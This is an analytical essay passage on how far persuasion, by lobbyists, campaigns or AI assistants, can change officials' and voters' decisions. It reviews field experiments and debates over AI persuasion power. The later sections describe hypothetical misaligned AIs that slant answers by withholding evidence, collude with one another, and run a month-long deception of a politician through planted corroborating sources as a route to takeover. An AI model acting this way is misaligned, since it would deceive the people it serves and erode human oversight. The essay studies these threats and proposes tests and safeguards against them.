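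*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between receiving a message and accepting it, much as the conversion chain does. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only acceptance. The comparison with campaign advertisements also leaves out reception, since an advertisement can reach millions of people who would never agree to a 14-minute conversation about politics.

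Rival persuaders could also cancel much of the effect. Participants in these experiments usually heard one side, but in a real dispute over a treaty, opponents would have chatbots too. In the closest test so far, Costello and colleagues found that later corrections could reverse the effect of an AI that had promoted a conspiracy theory. In Lin and colleagues' study, participants kept hearing from both campaigns after their conversations, and about a third of the effect remained. No experiment has yet had equally capable AIs argue opposite sides to the same people for weeks, as might happen in a close campaign.

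People with a strong interest in the outcome are probably harder to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues chose the first ten issues for *The Levers of Political Persuasion* partly because public support for them was moderate, which left room for opinions to change. Few participants stood to lose their job or a subsidy if they changed their minds. The smaller effects among American partisans suggest that commitment matters, but a partisan's loyalty to Trump or Harris is different from a fisherman's interest in keeping access to fishing grounds. A better test would be to recruit people who would gain or lose money from a policy and see whether AI could persuade them to take positions against their own interests.

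Researchers have also measured only actions that take little effort or money, such as signing a petition or giving away part of a £1 bonus. What people tell researchers about their vote may differ from how they actually vote. Researchers could use public records to check whether a conversation made people more likely to vote, but not whom they voted for, because ballots are secret.

The participants in these studies had no reason to think that a foreign government was behind the chatbot. Americans viewed China more favorably after watching influencers but not after watching Chinese state media, so the same chatbot might persuade fewer people if it said it spoke for a foreign ministry. Researchers could test this by giving participants identical conversations and changing only the name of the sponsor.

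## Field experiments on persuading officials directly

Some officials can change a policy just by changing their minds, unlike the citizens who argued with chatbots in those experiments. Persuading these officials skips most of the conversion chain, and researchers have run several field experiments in which mayors or state legislators went on to make real decisions. These field experiments are the closest thing to a controlled test of Nye's direct route, although none of the persuaders was a foreign government.

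### Brazilian mayors and tax reminders

Brazilian mayors are directly elected and have considerable personal power over local policy. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,818 mayors who attended a convention in Brasília in late 2016, shortly before their terms began. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue. A Brazilian instructor presented studies showing that reminder letters from the government get more people to pay their taxes, and explained what a good letter should mention, such as the deadline and possible fines. Interviewers phoned the towns 15 to 24 months later to ask whether they were sending reminders.

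Only 37.9 percent of the invited mayors came, and they may already have been keener than the rest to collect taxes. Hjort and colleagues therefore compared all the invited mayors with those who were not invited and scaled up the difference to allow for the low attendance, much as Kern and Hainmueller did with West German television.

Attending raised the use of reminders by 10.3 percentage points, from 31.7 percent in the group without invitations. Just over a third of those invited attended, so the invitation itself raised use by about 4 points, or roughly 34 more towns among the 881.

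The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95 percent interval from about zero to 21 points. But mayors and tax officials gave similar answers when the researchers analysed them separately, so mayors were probably not just telling the interviewers what they wanted to hear. The session also made tax officials' beliefs about the letters more accurate, although they had not attended, which suggests that mayors passed the information on.

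Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without any research behind it might have worked just as well. The mayors also already wanted more tax revenue, and they learned at the session about a cheap way to get it. A foreign government that asks for a military base or a vote at the United Nations usually has to persuade officials to want something new.

### Emails, phone calls and polls

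In other experiments, legislators heard what their voters wanted. Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University worked with a coalition campaigning for smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. According to 50CAN's *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), a guide from an American education campaign group, Bergan randomly divided 120 state legislators into two groups, and the coalition got its supporters to email only one group. MSUToday's *Ask the expert* gives his estimate that the emails raised support on critical votes by 20 percentage points.

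That is a very large effect for so few emails. *Writing Your Representatives*, a forum post on the cost of such campaigns, reports an average of about three per legislator. Each New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people, so three emails may have seemed like a lot. The true effect could also be much smaller, because a simple comparison would have a standard error of about nine points if the groups were equal in size and votes split about evenly.

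Bergan and Richard Cole ran a similar experiment on Michigan's 148 state legislators in 2011, when a coalition wanted a law requiring schools to have anti-bullying policies. They randomly assigned each legislator to receive either no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls from constituents. A consulting firm phoned the constituents, described the bill and offered to connect them to their legislator. Bergan (2015) reports in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* that legislators assigned calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. The effect did not detectably vary with the number of calls. He expects smaller effects on issues that get more publicity or divide the parties.

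Legislators may know little about what their voters think. Butler and Nickerson, in *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals before a special session in 2008. They gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the survey results for their own districts. In this group, legislators whose constituents supported the spending were much more likely to vote for it. 50CAN quotes the researchers as finding a correlation of nearly zero between constituents' support and the vote among the legislators who did not get the results.

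Coppock (2014), in *Information Spillovers*, reported that the experiment's total effect was twice the original estimate because legislators had shared the information with each other. In 2016 he corrected a coding error and found too little evidence to conclude that any sharing had changed votes. Some later work may still cite the larger effect.

The New Mexico experiment shows another way conversion can fail. A foreign government could win over a district's voters and gain nothing because their representative never finds out. It could inform the representative cheaply and openly by publishing local polls, but this would help only where the polls are favourable. Butler and Nickerson's treatment made legislators follow their voters more closely, and some voters opposed the spending.

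Emails and phone calls from constituents are harder for a foreign government to copy honestly, because it has no constituents in another country. If it secretly organised the calls, it would be using sharp power and would risk a backlash like the one that followed the donations scandal in Australia.

### Four lobbying campaigns with no detectable effect

Persuasion by professional lobbyists has a weaker record. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) report four experiments they ran in two American state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. They worked with three lobbyists, who gave randomly chosen legislators research about bills or budget items that mattered to the lobbyists' causes or employers.

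| Issue and region | Legislators | What the lobbyist did | Measure of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' bills, Southeast | 81 | A volunteer advocate briefed legislators in person | Cosponsoring a bill |
| College funding, Northeast | 210 | A college's lobbyist emailed a research summary | Tweeting support |
| College funding, Northeast, a year later | 206 | The same lobbyist emailed and posted a summary | Tweeting support |
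| Student aid, Northeast | 196 | The head of a trade association emailed forecasts of economic benefits | Tweeting support |

In the first three experiments, legislators the lobbyists targeted were 1 to 3 percentage points less likely to show support than the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the fourth, no legislator in either group tweeted. Legislators who received the college lobbyist's research in both years were no more supportive than those who received it in neither year.

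The three experiments that used Twitter are weak tests of persuasion. A legislator who was persuaded but did not tweet would count as unpersuaded, and only 2.4 percent of the legislators who never received the college lobbyist's research tweeted their support in the second year. In the two college funding experiments, the lobbyist asked every legislator to tweet, so the comparison shows only whether adding a research summary to the request helped.

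The veterans' experiment is much more informative because it used face-to-face meetings and a more serious outcome. The advocate, a disabled veteran with good contacts in the legislature, met 22 of the 24 legislators on his list but did not increase their support. A nonpartisan member of the legislature's staff gave the same information to another randomly chosen group, and those legislators became about 4 percentage points more likely to cosponsor a bill. This estimate adjusts for the staff member having been assigned, by chance, some of the more popular bills. A similar experiment with the same staff member a year earlier found an increase of about 5 points.

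Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators are cautious about information from lobbyists. They also summarise two of other researchers' experiments, which only partly support this. Alan Yan found that a phone call from an interest group's employee did not win legislators' votes, but he found some evidence that calls from constituents did. Christian Grose and colleagues found that lobbying on an education budget increased legislators' public support by 12 points, but only when the lobbyist made the case over dinner instead of in the capitol building. The setting may have built trust, but a free dinner is also a small payment, so it is hard to say whether this was soft power.

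### Easy requests and trusted messengers

The requests in the successful experiments were fairly easy to grant. Reminder letters are cheap and offend few people, and the parties had not taken clear positions on the bullying bill. Officials who have never taken a public position on an issue can also agree to a request without explaining a reversal. Persuasion probably works best under these conditions, but none of the experiments varied them at random.

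These factors also do not neatly separate the successes from the failures. A tweet costs less than a letter to every taxpayer, yet the lobbyists could not get legislators to write one. Nine of the 16 veterans' bills became law, so they cannot have faced overwhelming opposition, though business groups opposed one that encouraged employers to give veterans a paid day off. The messenger is the only one of these factors that researchers changed while keeping the information the same, and changing it affected the results.

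Once an official is persuaded, the effect on policy depends largely on that official's own authority. A convinced mayor can order the town's tax office to send the letters, but a convinced legislator has only one vote. Suppose a campaign makes every member of a 100-seat chamber 12 percentage points more likely to vote for a bill. If the bill would otherwise have received about 45 votes, it should now get about 57 and pass. If it would have received about 30, it should get about 42 and fail, even though the campaign persuaded just as many members.

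Persuaders also have to get a meeting. In an experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman that 50CAN describes, an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members. Senior policymakers were three to four times more likely to make themselves available if the request described them as campaign donors instead of constituents. Foreign governments cannot legally donate to American campaigns, but their ambassadors have other ways to get meetings.

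### How officials respond to evidence

Once officials are listening, they seem to treat evidence much as other people do. In a second experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 Brazilian municipal officials, mostly mayors, how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their towns. The officials could then use lottery tickets for a trip to the United States to buy the results of a study, and some received the results free. They offered tickets worth about $36 on average. After seeing the results, they moved about a third of the way towards them:

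new estimate ≈ old estimate + ⅓ × (study's result − old estimate)

On average, an official who expected a gain of 10 points and read about a study that found 40 would therefore raise that estimate to about 20, though about a quarter of officials did not change their estimates at all. The researchers measured the change within minutes, so they could not tell how long it lasted.

Officials paid some attention to the quality of the evidence, but less than they should have under a simple statistical model. A study in Colombia had about 11 times as many participants as one in Jamaica, so under the model officials should have given it about 11 times as much weight relative to their existing beliefs. They gave it 1.8 times as much. Hjort and colleagues note that Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville also found that policymakers react too little to how precise a result is. Vivalt and Coville found that policymakers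 respond more strongly to results that are better than they expected, but Hjort and colleagues saw little sign of this.

The Brazilian officials did not generally resist evidence that contradicted their views, but few people have strong political loyalties about the size of a gain in test scores. Officials are less open-minded on more divisive subjects. MSUToday describes surveys by Daniel Butler and Adam Dynes in which American state and local policymakers judged imaginary constituents who had written to them about a controversial policy. The policymakers rated constituents who disagreed with them as less knowledgeable. Bergan and two colleagues found the same with emails about the minimum wage, although officials were more likely to accept that a writer who disagreed with them understood the issue when the email cited a study.

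Ordinary people have similar biases. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer pooled 162 comparisons from experiments on both elites and the general public, and concluded that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups make decisions. Many of the differences in their opinions come from the elites' demographic traits, such as education and sex, more than from their expertise. This makes it more reasonable to use experiments on ordinary people to predict how an official would react to an argument. They are less useful for predicting what the official would then do, because a minister who privately agrees still has a party, a budget and a prime minister to consider.

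AI can already write letters that officials answer. In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University sent more than 30,000 advocacy emails to American state legislators, some written by students and some by GPT-3, an early language model. The legislators replied to the AI's emails only about two percentage points less often than to the students'. But a reply doesn't mean a legislator will vote as asked, and sending more messages may not help. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, which surveyed state legislators, argues that email has made sending ten thousand messages about as cheap as sending a hundred. It found that the volume of these cheap messages had either no effect or a negative effect on legislators, who cared more about whether they trusted the sender. AI makes individually written letters cheap too, so officials may come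 to discount those as well.

### From town halls to national governments

National leaders hear from far more people than state legislators do. A member of the US Congress typically received 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013, according to *Writing Your Representatives*. The post estimates that changing the outcome of one vote would take about 17,000 messages in Michigan and 2.2 million in Congress. These figures are very rough because they extrapolate from Bergan's two experiments, and the post's range for Congress runs from 810,000 to 17 million. Camp and colleagues point out that so many people and events compete to influence legislators that each can have a large effect only occasionally.

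The results probably apply best to technical regulation. An official choosing a testing standard for imported machinery may have no fixed opinion, face little public attention and have the authority to decide, much like a mayor considering reminder letters. Officials are harder to persuade on tariffs because the protected industries know exactly what they would lose and employ their own lobbyists.

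Decisions about war differ most from those in the experiments. The Turkish parliament's vote on American troops in March 2003 was so close that an effect of one percentage point would have changed the result. But its members were already under heavy pressure from both sides, so one more briefing would have had much less effect than three emails did in New Hampshire.

A foreign government's representative also has an obvious interest in the answer, so they are more like Camp and colleagues' lobbyists than like the legislature's own staff member. Officials seem to mind foreign evidence less. The Brazilian officials gave American studies as much weight as those from Colombia and Jamaica, though the United States had nothing to gain from their opinion of a children's programme. A government with good arguments may therefore do better if someone the leader already trusts presents them, as Gorbachev's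 scientific adviser did for the American seismologists.

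## Whether AI persuasion escapes the limits on conversion

An AI assistant that an official consults every day could become a trusted messenger, which foreign governments rarely have. Some writers expect such persuasion to give an advanced AI, or whoever controls it, great political power. Others think AI will face the same obstacles as radio stations, influencers and lobbyists.

### Why some expect persuasion to bring power

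The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He listed six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world, including social manipulation. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, lists the uses of social manipulation as escaping human control, getting support and encouraging people to do what the AI wants. Bostrom meant these powers to be relative to other agents nearby. An AI that argued better than any human, but no better than several other AIs with different goals, might not have the social manipulation superpower.

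Holden Karnofsky, who directed AI strategy at the funder Open Philanthropy, put more weight on numbers. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he argued that AIs with roughly human skills would endanger civilisation if they wanted to disempower people and were about as numerous as people. He defended a similar view in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023). On this view, an AI hardly needs to argue better than a good canvasser, because one model can hold millions of conversations at once, far more than a canvassing firm's staff can.

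In an October 2023 post reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence." Two years later, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he focused more on accidental persuasion. He said that if the whole world talks to one model that keeps learning from its users, it might subtly convince them of something nobody intended. His interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that as a professor he found people pretty hard to persuade.

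The online essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* disputes the idea that politics is like an efficient market, in which people adapt to any new trick and push back. It argues that Lenin and Bonaparte took power anyway, and that an AI could back many ambitious people at once and drop the ones who failed. The AI could also concentrate on the heads of AI companies, whose products reach almost everyone. The weakness of this plan is that anyone the AI dropped could expose it. An AI that backed a hundred would-be rulers would leave dozens of disappointed people who knew what it had been doing.

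### Why others expect it to fall short

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think human persuaders are already close to the limit of what is possible. They gave little weight to a test in which AI tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily.

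An online reply, *AI is not normal technology*, called the prediction false or soon to be false. Taken literally, the prediction has not been disproved, since no experiment has got people to give up anything they would badly miss. Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning is harder to defend. They wrote that human slowness is irrelevant in most areas, but in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) the AI beat champion debaters largely because it could write faster. However, the prediction allowed the humans to work in teams with simple automated tools, and a team of canvassers with a bank of ready-written facts might close much of the gap.

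In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay (2025) base their scepticism on evidence from elections. They note that online advertisers spent $1.35 billion on Google and Meta during the 2024 American presidential election. They also cite an analysis of 40 field experiments, which estimated that the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choices in general elections was zero. In another study, researchers showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. AI makes messages cheaper to produce, but voters' loyalties and the amount of other material competing for their attention still limit persuasion.

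Most people try to ignore advertisements, though, and they ask an assistant for help. *Don't Panic (Yet)* also describes when persuasion works: people accept strange claims about how the continents formed because scientists have shown themselves to be competent and reliable. A chatbot that correctly answers someone's questions about tax forms and medicines for a year could earn similar trust, so Simon and Altay's explanation is a reason to treat the chatbot differently from an advertisement.

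More recent sceptics partly accept this. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect that most people will keep consuming little political news even if they use AI constantly, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult. But they see a larger danger where a state controls the development of AI and builds its preferred narratives into the technology. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon worries more that governments and news media will erode trust in themselves by using AI carelessly. Narayanan and Kapoor observe in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the election manipulation many predicted has not materialised. That is good evidence against a threat from crude campaigns but weaker evidence against one from slanted models, because voters could easily miss the slant.

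### What a daily assistant changes

Reaching an audience has been one of the hardest parts of foreign persuasion, from Radio Liberty to Chinese state television. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. These users come with their own questions, so nobody has to draw them away from other entertainment.

Most people who use AI assistants never ask about a foreign military base or a vote at the United Nations. The company that runs the assistant also controls access to its users. A foreign ministry that launched its own political chatbot would still have to find people willing to use it.

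An assistant can also answer each person's objections as they come up, which no broadcaster could do. Knowing someone's profile added little to persuasion in Hackenburg and colleagues' largest study, though a year of private conversations might add more. *Risks from AI persuasion* gives a reason to expect that people evolved strong defences against manipulation, since those whom any stranger could manipulate would have fared badly. But those defences would have evolved against people one has little reason to trust, so they may protect less well against an adviser that has been useful every day for years.

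AI may change persuasion most after a message arrives, when people decide what to make of it. Friends, newspapers and local politicians used to dominate this stage of the conversion chain, but now many people can also ask an AI assistant. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay from early 2026, points out that an AI would often not have to lie, because it could highlight some evidence and ignore the rest. Someone who asks for the best arguments against a treaty and gets only weak ones will probably conclude that the treaty is sound. Withholding evidence in this way is more like censorship than debate, so we can learn little about its effects from experiments in which a chatbot openly argues for a position.

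### What it leaves in place

AI doesn't change what people stand to gain or lose. A country that needs American protection from Russia will still need it after its minister talks to a chatbot. But AI can change what people believe about their interests, and those beliefs are often vague. Manufacturers know how a new standard for imported machinery would affect them, but few citizens do.

Public opinion still puts little pressure on leaders over issues that are not salient. AI got people to sign petitions in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, and such petitions can add pressure, at least until officials learn to discount them.

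Rivals can use AI too, which is the most serious difficulty for anyone who hopes to gain power by open persuasion. According to the essay on misaligned AIs, rivalry may not be a dependable safeguard, because competing AIs might collude or never see each other's work. A politician who watched two of them disagree might also distrust both, or keep believing a favourite. These outcomes are possible, but only if the politician has no human colleagues who can check the facts.

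People may also turn against a persuader when they notice the attempt. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine a campaigner or a chatbot contacting them about an issue on which they disagreed with the campaign. In some versions, the campaigner or chatbot used persuasion techniques and adapted its arguments to the person's replies. The paper describes penalties both for trying to persuade and for using AI. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that even a small amount of teaching about AI helps people resist. Neither this backlash nor such teaching does much to protect people from an assistant whose slant they have no reason to suspect.

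### A hidden shift and an open one

A small hidden effect on many people can win more votes than a large open effect on a few. In a hypothetical country, 10 million voters are evenly divided before a referendum, and 40 percent of them use the same assistant. On a policy question, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla measured an effect of 1 percentage point from eight weeks of hidden arguments and 21 points from one openly persuasive conversation. Assume that the assistant has the same effects, and that an open campaign invites everyone and 73 in every 8,000 people accept, the share willing to discuss politics with an AI in the *Science* report.

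| | Hidden arguments | Open conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents who take part | 2,000,000 | about 45,600 |
| Share who change sides | 1% | 21% |
| Votes changed | 20,000 | about 9,600 |
| Change in the margin | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |

Each switch changes the margin by two votes.

The hidden campaign wins about twice as many votes, but this depends on a very small estimated effect. The two campaigns would be about level if the hidden effect were really half a point, or if 1.9 percent of people accepted the open conversation instead of 0.9 percent. But the hidden arguments could continue until polling day, while most of the effect of an open conversation would fade within a month.

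Neither campaign would have reversed Moldova's 2024 referendum, which passed by about 0.7 points, unless far more voters had used the assistant or accepted the conversation. The hidden campaign could change a result only if its side would otherwise have lost by less than 0.4 points. If winning margins in such contests were spread evenly between 0 and 20 points (another invented figure), that would happen in about one contest in a hundred. The chance would be smaller in a presidential race between well-known candidates.

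In a legislature, the open campaign may do better. A referendum counts every vote, so 20,000 switches can matter. Legislators usually learn about public opinion from polls of perhaps a thousand people, which have a margin of error of about 3 points and would not detect a 0.2-point shift in support. But if the open campaign invited supporters as well as opponents, and asked the roughly 91,000 people who accepted to sign a petition, it would gain 12,000 to 18,000 extra signatures if the effects matched the 13 to 20 percentage points found in the petition experiments. Legislators would notice those signatures, though they might not change their votes.

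### Officials who already use AI

Persuading officials directly would make most of this arithmetic unnecessary, and many officials and their staff already work with AI. Four congressional staffers told Politico that using AI is becoming routine in the House, according to Stan's *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (2026). They and outside groups use Claude and ChatGPT to draft bills. Senate offices also have chatbots but may not use the most advanced tools, according to McDaniel's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026). In the executive branch, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in January 2026 that the Pentagon would add Elon Musk's chatbot Grok to its network, alongside Google's AI.

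The House has lawyers who check the wording of bills. One person who has advised their office said it spends longer fixing AI-written drafts than it would writing them from scratch. The office prepared 30,494 bills in the last full two-year Congress. At the same workload, its current 78 attorneys would handle about 390 bills each, and 58 percent of them have less than ten years' service. The attorneys can catch a badly written clause, but it isn't their job to check whether a member proposed the bill because of a summary that left out much of the evidence.

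None of this shows that AI has changed a vote, since staff may turn to it only after the member has decided what to do. In the experiment with veterans' bills, information from a nonpartisan staff member raised support by about 4 percentage points, but the same information from an advocate did not. Staff who regard an AI assistant as a neutral tool may treat its information more like the staff member's than the advocate's, and so might be persuaded by it.

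If an assistant had the same effect on the votes of all 435 members of the House, about 17 would change sides, enough to turn a 226 to 209 defeat into a victory by the same score. But party leaders pressure members before close votes, and cosponsoring a popular veterans' bill is much easier than breaking with one's party.

Relying on the same assistant could also weaken the protection that comes from requiring several approvals. Suppose a policy needs the agreement of a minister, a cabinet and two legislative chambers, and each independently has a 50 percent chance of agreeing. The policy then has about a 6 percent chance of passing. Persuasion that raises one of them to a 60 percent chance of agreeing increases the policy's chance to only 7.5 percent. If all four rely on an assistant that has this effect on each of them, the policy's chance rises to about 13 percent, and their agreement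 still looks like four separate judgments.

Blocking a policy is easier because one refusal is enough. If each of the four has a 90 percent chance of agreeing, the policy succeeds 66 percent of the time, but making one of them undecided, with a 50 percent chance of agreeing, cuts this to 36 percent. AI may be well suited to blocking policies, since in one experiment it weakened people's views but did not strengthen them.

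### A state, a company or the AI itself

A state that uses AI to persuade foreigners has the least access. Its diplomats can use AI to prepare better arguments, but foreign officials know whom the diplomats work for. Believers in AI persuasion can reply that a state could influence the assistants people already trust, by controlling the companies that make them or secretly tampering with their training. Sceptics can answer that people who rely on a Chinese model may still ignore what it says about China.

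Comparing a country's positions on different subjects would help to settle this. Chinese and American models probably give different answers about some UN resolutions and similar answers about others. If a country's officials adopt Chinese models and the government then moves towards Beijing only on the subjects where the answers differ, the models are a likely cause. Loans or trade would be more likely to affect its positions on both groups of subjects, though researchers would have to allow for China caring more about those where the answers differ.

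An AI company already has the audience and the trust, but it could lose both. Altman told Cowen that taking payment to rank a worse hotel above a better one would probably be catastrophic for ChatGPT's relationship with its users. The sceptics' best reply is that if a slant is strong enough to change many minds, outside researchers should be able to detect it by asking the model the same questions. But researchers have to know which questions to ask, and if nobody intended the slant, there would be no incriminating memo for an employee to leak.

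Companies release new versions of their models on known dates, so researchers could treat each release as a natural experiment. They could record how a new version changes its answers to questions about obscure policies, then check whether its regular users' opinions shift in the same direction, compared with users of a rival assistant. They could do the same with the positions that legislative offices take. If neither shifts even after a large change in the answers, the sceptics are probably right that daily use gives a company little power over policy.

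An AI with its own aims might do more than slant an answer. The essay on misaligned AIs describes a hypothetical politician whose assistant claims that a longtime adviser is secretly working against them. Over the next month, a chief of staff, a think tank report and letters from constituents all seem to confirm the claim, because the same AI has influenced each of them. The politician once ignored the assistant's warning about infrastructure and suffered for it, so this time they listen. Politicians who refuse to trust such capable assistants might lose to rivals who trust them.

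However, the accused adviser would have every reason to fight back and could ask for an investigation. Narayanan and Kapoor would also rather limit what such a system can reach and audit what it does than rely on its motives. The essay itself proposes preventing copies of an AI across government from sharing a large memory, which would make the month-long deception harder to coordinate. In a comment on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, one reader asks what an AI would do with political power if it still needed humans to keep civilisation running. Another answers that it would convince everyone it was safe and speed up the deployment of robots.

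Researchers could test the central claim with former officials who agree to run a simulated department for several weeks, knowing that the exercise might involve deception. Their AI assistant would give excellent advice on everything except one important matter, where it would recommend something against their interests and support it with misleading evidence. Half of the officials would also have a rival AI and a human adviser who knew the subject. If most officials in both groups followed the bad advice, AI persuasion would have worked despite the officials' self-interest and the competing advisers, a result Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect. If only those without the other advisers followed it, the danger would lie mainly in letting one system supply all of an official's information.
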